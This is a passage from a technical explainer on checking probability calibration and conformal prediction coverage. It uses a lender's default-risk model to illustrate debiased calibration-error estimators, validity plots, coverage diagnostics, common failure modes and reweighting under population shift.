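They found signs of this in practice after applying Platt scaling to an image classifier. On 25,000 ImageNet photographs, the classifier's measured error was about 2 points with 15 bins and at least twice that with finer bins. Finer bins hide less error but make the estimate noisier. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that the bias from noise becomes negligible only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of test cases. For a continuous score, the lender usually can't tell whether the bias from binning or the bias from noise is larger.

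### Estimators that reduce the bias

The bias from noise is easy to remove if the lender squares the gaps instead of taking absolute values. Noise then adds p(1 − p)/m on average to a bin with m test cases and a true default rate p, however large the real gap is. For a bin with prediction v and observed rate ȳ, the corrected squared gap is

(v − ȳ)² − ȳ(1 − ȳ)/(m − 1).

Suppose a model predicts a 9.0% risk of default for each of 500 borrowers, and 51 of them (10.2%) default. The squared gap is 0.000144, and subtracting the correction of 0.000184 gives a slightly negative result. The gap of 1.2 points is therefore no larger than chance would produce.

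Meteorologists devised this estimator, and Kumar and colleagues proved that the number of test cases it needs grows with √B instead of B, because the remaining errors partly cancel across bins. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) gives an approximate correction for ECE. The correction simulates fresh noise in every bin and subtracts the average increase in ECE that the noise causes.

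The same review warns that tests based on the uncorrected estimate reject well-calibrated models too often. *T-Cal* (2022) therefore bases a formal test on the corrected squared error. A lender can also run a simple test by simulation. It draws a default or non-default for every test loan from the model's predicted probabilities, computes the ECE, and repeats this 1,000 times. If the ECE on the actual outcomes is above 95% of the simulated values, the model is probably miscalibrated.

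Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, estimate calibration error without bins. They divide the test cases into five parts and, for each part, learn a correction from the other four. Where the correction would raise a prediction f, they record the outcome minus f, and where it would lower it, they record f minus the outcome. They average these numbers over all five parts to get the estimate.

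If the correction always has the right sign, the estimate equals the true ECE on average, and wrong signs can only lower that average. Noise in the outcomes averages out because the sign used for each case comes from other cases.

They tested this on 176 binary classifiers with simulated outcomes, so they knew the true error. Most estimators that used the same cases for learning and measuring overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of trials, while versions of the new method did so in 13% to 34%. The new method's median estimate was 84% of the true ECE. However, ordinary ECE with 15 equal-count bins was about as accurate as the default version, so the new method's main advantage for two classes is that the direction of its bias is known. They also proved that no estimator can be unbiased in general.

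### Validity plots

The ECE is an average, so it can hide one very bad bin. Gupta and Ramdas propose the validity plot, which shows for every ε the share of cases whose prediction is within ε of the true average. In their illustration, ten equally filled bins have errors of 0.15, 0.2, 0.8, 1.6, 1.7, 1.9, 2.2, 2.9, 3.9 and 7.1 points. The curve rises by a tenth at each of these values, so 80% of cases have an error of at most 3 points and 90% at most 4. The area above the curve is the ECE, about 2.2 points.

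For per-bin calibration, they plot the share of repeated experiments in which every bin's error is at most ε. The illustrated model would fail at any ε below 7.1 points. Noise makes both curves too low on average, just as it makes measured ECE too high. The plots also don't show whether predictions are too high or too low, which a reliability diagram shows by plotting observed rates against predictions.

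### Finding groups that nobody listed

Checking a list of groups can reveal only errors that show up in those groups' averages. In a diagnostic from December 2025, Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026, *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*) instead label each test case as a hit or a miss and train a classifier to predict hits from the features. If coverage were 90% at every feature value, no classifier could do better than predicting a 90% chance of a hit for every case.

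The calculation resembles the one for ECE without bins. For each case, a classifier trained on other cases predicts whether coverage is above or below 90%. If it predicts above, the case contributes its result (1 for a hit, 0 for a miss) minus 0.9. If it predicts below, the case contributes 0.9 minus its result. The average contribution is, in expectation, a lower bound on the average distance between coverage and 90%.

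With the lender's single threshold of $640, coverage is 80% among the self-employed and 91.1% among everyone else. A classifier that learned this difference would give a coverage error of 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1.1, or about 2 points. The lender can also separate the two terms to see how much of the error is under-coverage.

Braun and colleagues compared diagnostics on two sets of intervals for simulated data with eight features, only one of which affected the noise. The first set had a constant width, so its coverage was off by 9.8 points on average. The second had exactly 90% coverage at every feature value. The table shows the results with 1,500 test cases.

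| Diagnostic | Constant width | Correct everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 9.1 points | −0.5 points |
| Average gap over clusters of similar cases | 1.6 points | 1.4 points |
| Coverage in the worst cluster | 86.8% | 88.1% |
| Coverage in the worst slice of feature space | 74.0% | 79.0% |

The clusters mixed cases with high and low noise, so their coverage looked nearly the same for both sets of intervals. The search for the worst slice raised a false alarm, since with eight features some slice always looks bad by chance. Measures that compare coverage across interval widths couldn't detect the problem either, because the faulty intervals all had the same width.

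Clustering is a weak way to choose groups, and an analyst who had divided the cases by the one important feature would have found the error. The classifier is most useful when nobody knows which feature matters. A result near zero is only weak evidence of good coverage, because the classifier may have missed a pattern and can't find a group that the recorded features don't identify.

The lender may want to know where the errors are, as well as how large. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) learns pockets of miscalibration from outcomes, freezes them, and then audits them. In simulations that used real intensive-care records and had no true error, the audit raised a false alarm in at most 0.4% of runs, against an allowed 1.25%.

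### How guarantees fail

**Groups chosen after seeing the calibration data.** Suppose the lender looks at 40 occupations with 125 calibration loans each, all with a true coverage of 90%. By chance, the occupation with the highest measured coverage will be at about 95%. If the lender narrows the intervals for that occupation until they cover 90% of its calibration loans, true coverage falls to about 85%. Measured coverage on the calibration loans will still be 90%, so the lender needs fresh loans from the same occupation to detect the drop.

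**If the calibration set was also used for training or tuning**, its errors are too small, and so is the threshold. If the errors are 20% smaller than those on new loans and roughly normal, coverage on new loans is 81%. Coverage on the reused loans is still 90%, because the lender chose the threshold to give that coverage on them. On new loans, the typical signs of reuse are larger errors than in calibration and coverage below 90% in nearly every group.

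**Group membership unknown at deployment.** Suppose self-employed borrowers should get a threshold of $820 and others $620, but 30% of the self-employed apply as employees. Those applicants get the smaller threshold, which covers only 79% of them, so coverage among all the self-employed falls from 90% to 87%. If the lender checks coverage by recorded status, it will find 90% among the declared self-employed and 89.6% among the rest. The lender has to verify the true status of some test borrowers to see the problem.

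**Tied scores.** In split conformal prediction, ties at the threshold push coverage above the target. The lender can count the calibration scores that exactly equal the threshold. If they are 5% of the scores, coverage may be up to about 5 points too high. In histogram binning, ties at a bin edge can give identical applications different predictions. The lender can check for this by submitting the same application twice.

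### When the population changes

A change in the population invalidates a guarantee even if the lender made no mistake. To detect the change, the test loans must be more recent than the calibration loans. Many analysts instead pool the two sets and average coverage over many random splits. *A Gentle Introduction* recommends this for finding bugs, but it can't detect a change in the population, because if no scores tie, the expected coverage is k/(n + 1) for any pool of loans, where the threshold is the kth smallest of the n calibration scores. The lender can see a change in the mix of applications immediately, but can see a change in how borrowers repay only when outcomes arrive.

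If only the mix has changed, the lender can use the reweighted bins of Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas. Let w(x) be the likelihood ratio, meaning how common an application x is now divided by how common it was in the calibration data. The estimate of the new default rate in a bin is

the sum of w(Xᵢ)Yᵢ / the sum of w(Xᵢ),

where both sums run over the calibration loans in the bin.

If the self-employed share of applicants doubles, w is again 2 for the self-employed and 0.89 for others. Suppose a bin holds 100 self-employed borrowers with 21 defaults and 400 others with 24. The old estimate is 45/500, or 9.0%. The new one is (2 × 21 + 0.89 × 24)/(2 × 100 + 0.89 × 400), or 11.4%.

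If w always lies between L and U, then with probability at least 1 − δ every bin's estimate is within

c × (U/L)² × √(B log(6B/δ) / (2n))

of its new default rate, where c is an unspecified constant and n must be large enough. Here U/L is 2.25, so the factor is about 5. This is very cautious, since the weights in the example raise the standard error by only about 30%, from 1.3 to 1.7 points. With estimated weights, the guarantee holds only in the limit, and only if the estimates converge to the true ratios.

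Conformal thresholds can use the same weights. The lender takes the smallest threshold at which the calibration loans scoring at or below it carry 90% of the total weight. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, proved a calibration-set guarantee for this method. The probability that coverage falls more than γ below the target is at most exp(−2nγ²/U²), which is the simple bound for unchanged populations with n replaced by n/U².

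A sharper version of the bound depends mainly on the average of w over the share α of the new population where w is largest. In Pournaderi's example, a subgroup grows from 0.05% of the population to 1%, and w reaches its maximum of about 21 there. A bound based on that maximum is as loose as if the calibration set were 21 times smaller. With α = 5%, however, the subgroup makes up only a fifth of the 5% where w is largest, and the average of w over that 5% is 5.2.

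For the lender's 5,000 loans, the simple bound guarantees at least 86.5% coverage with 95% confidence when the self-employed share doubles, and the sharper one guarantees 88.5%. Raising the target to 91.5% is enough to guarantee 90%. Pournaderi also proved that for any method with a single estimated threshold, there is some distribution of scores for which the error grows with the difference between the two populations.

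In a recession, reweighting doesn't help, and the lender needs recent outcomes.

### A checklist for published claims

- Check that the test cases played no part in training, tuning, calibration or the choice of groups.
- Find out whether the guarantee averages over calibration sets or applies to the one actually used.
- Look up the number of test cases in the smallest group. With fewer than 100, the standard error at 90% coverage is above 3 points.
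- Count all the groups that the authors tested, including any they left out of the results, and look for a correction.
- For an ECE, ask how many bins the authors used and what a perfectly calibrated model would have scored on the same test set.
- Look for interval widths or squared errors beside the coverage or calibration figures, since useless predictions can pass both kinds of test.
- Ask whether the user will know each new case's group, and how the method handles tied scores.
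- Compare the dates and sources of the test data with the intended use. If the authors reweighted the data, look for the largest weight and how they estimated it.
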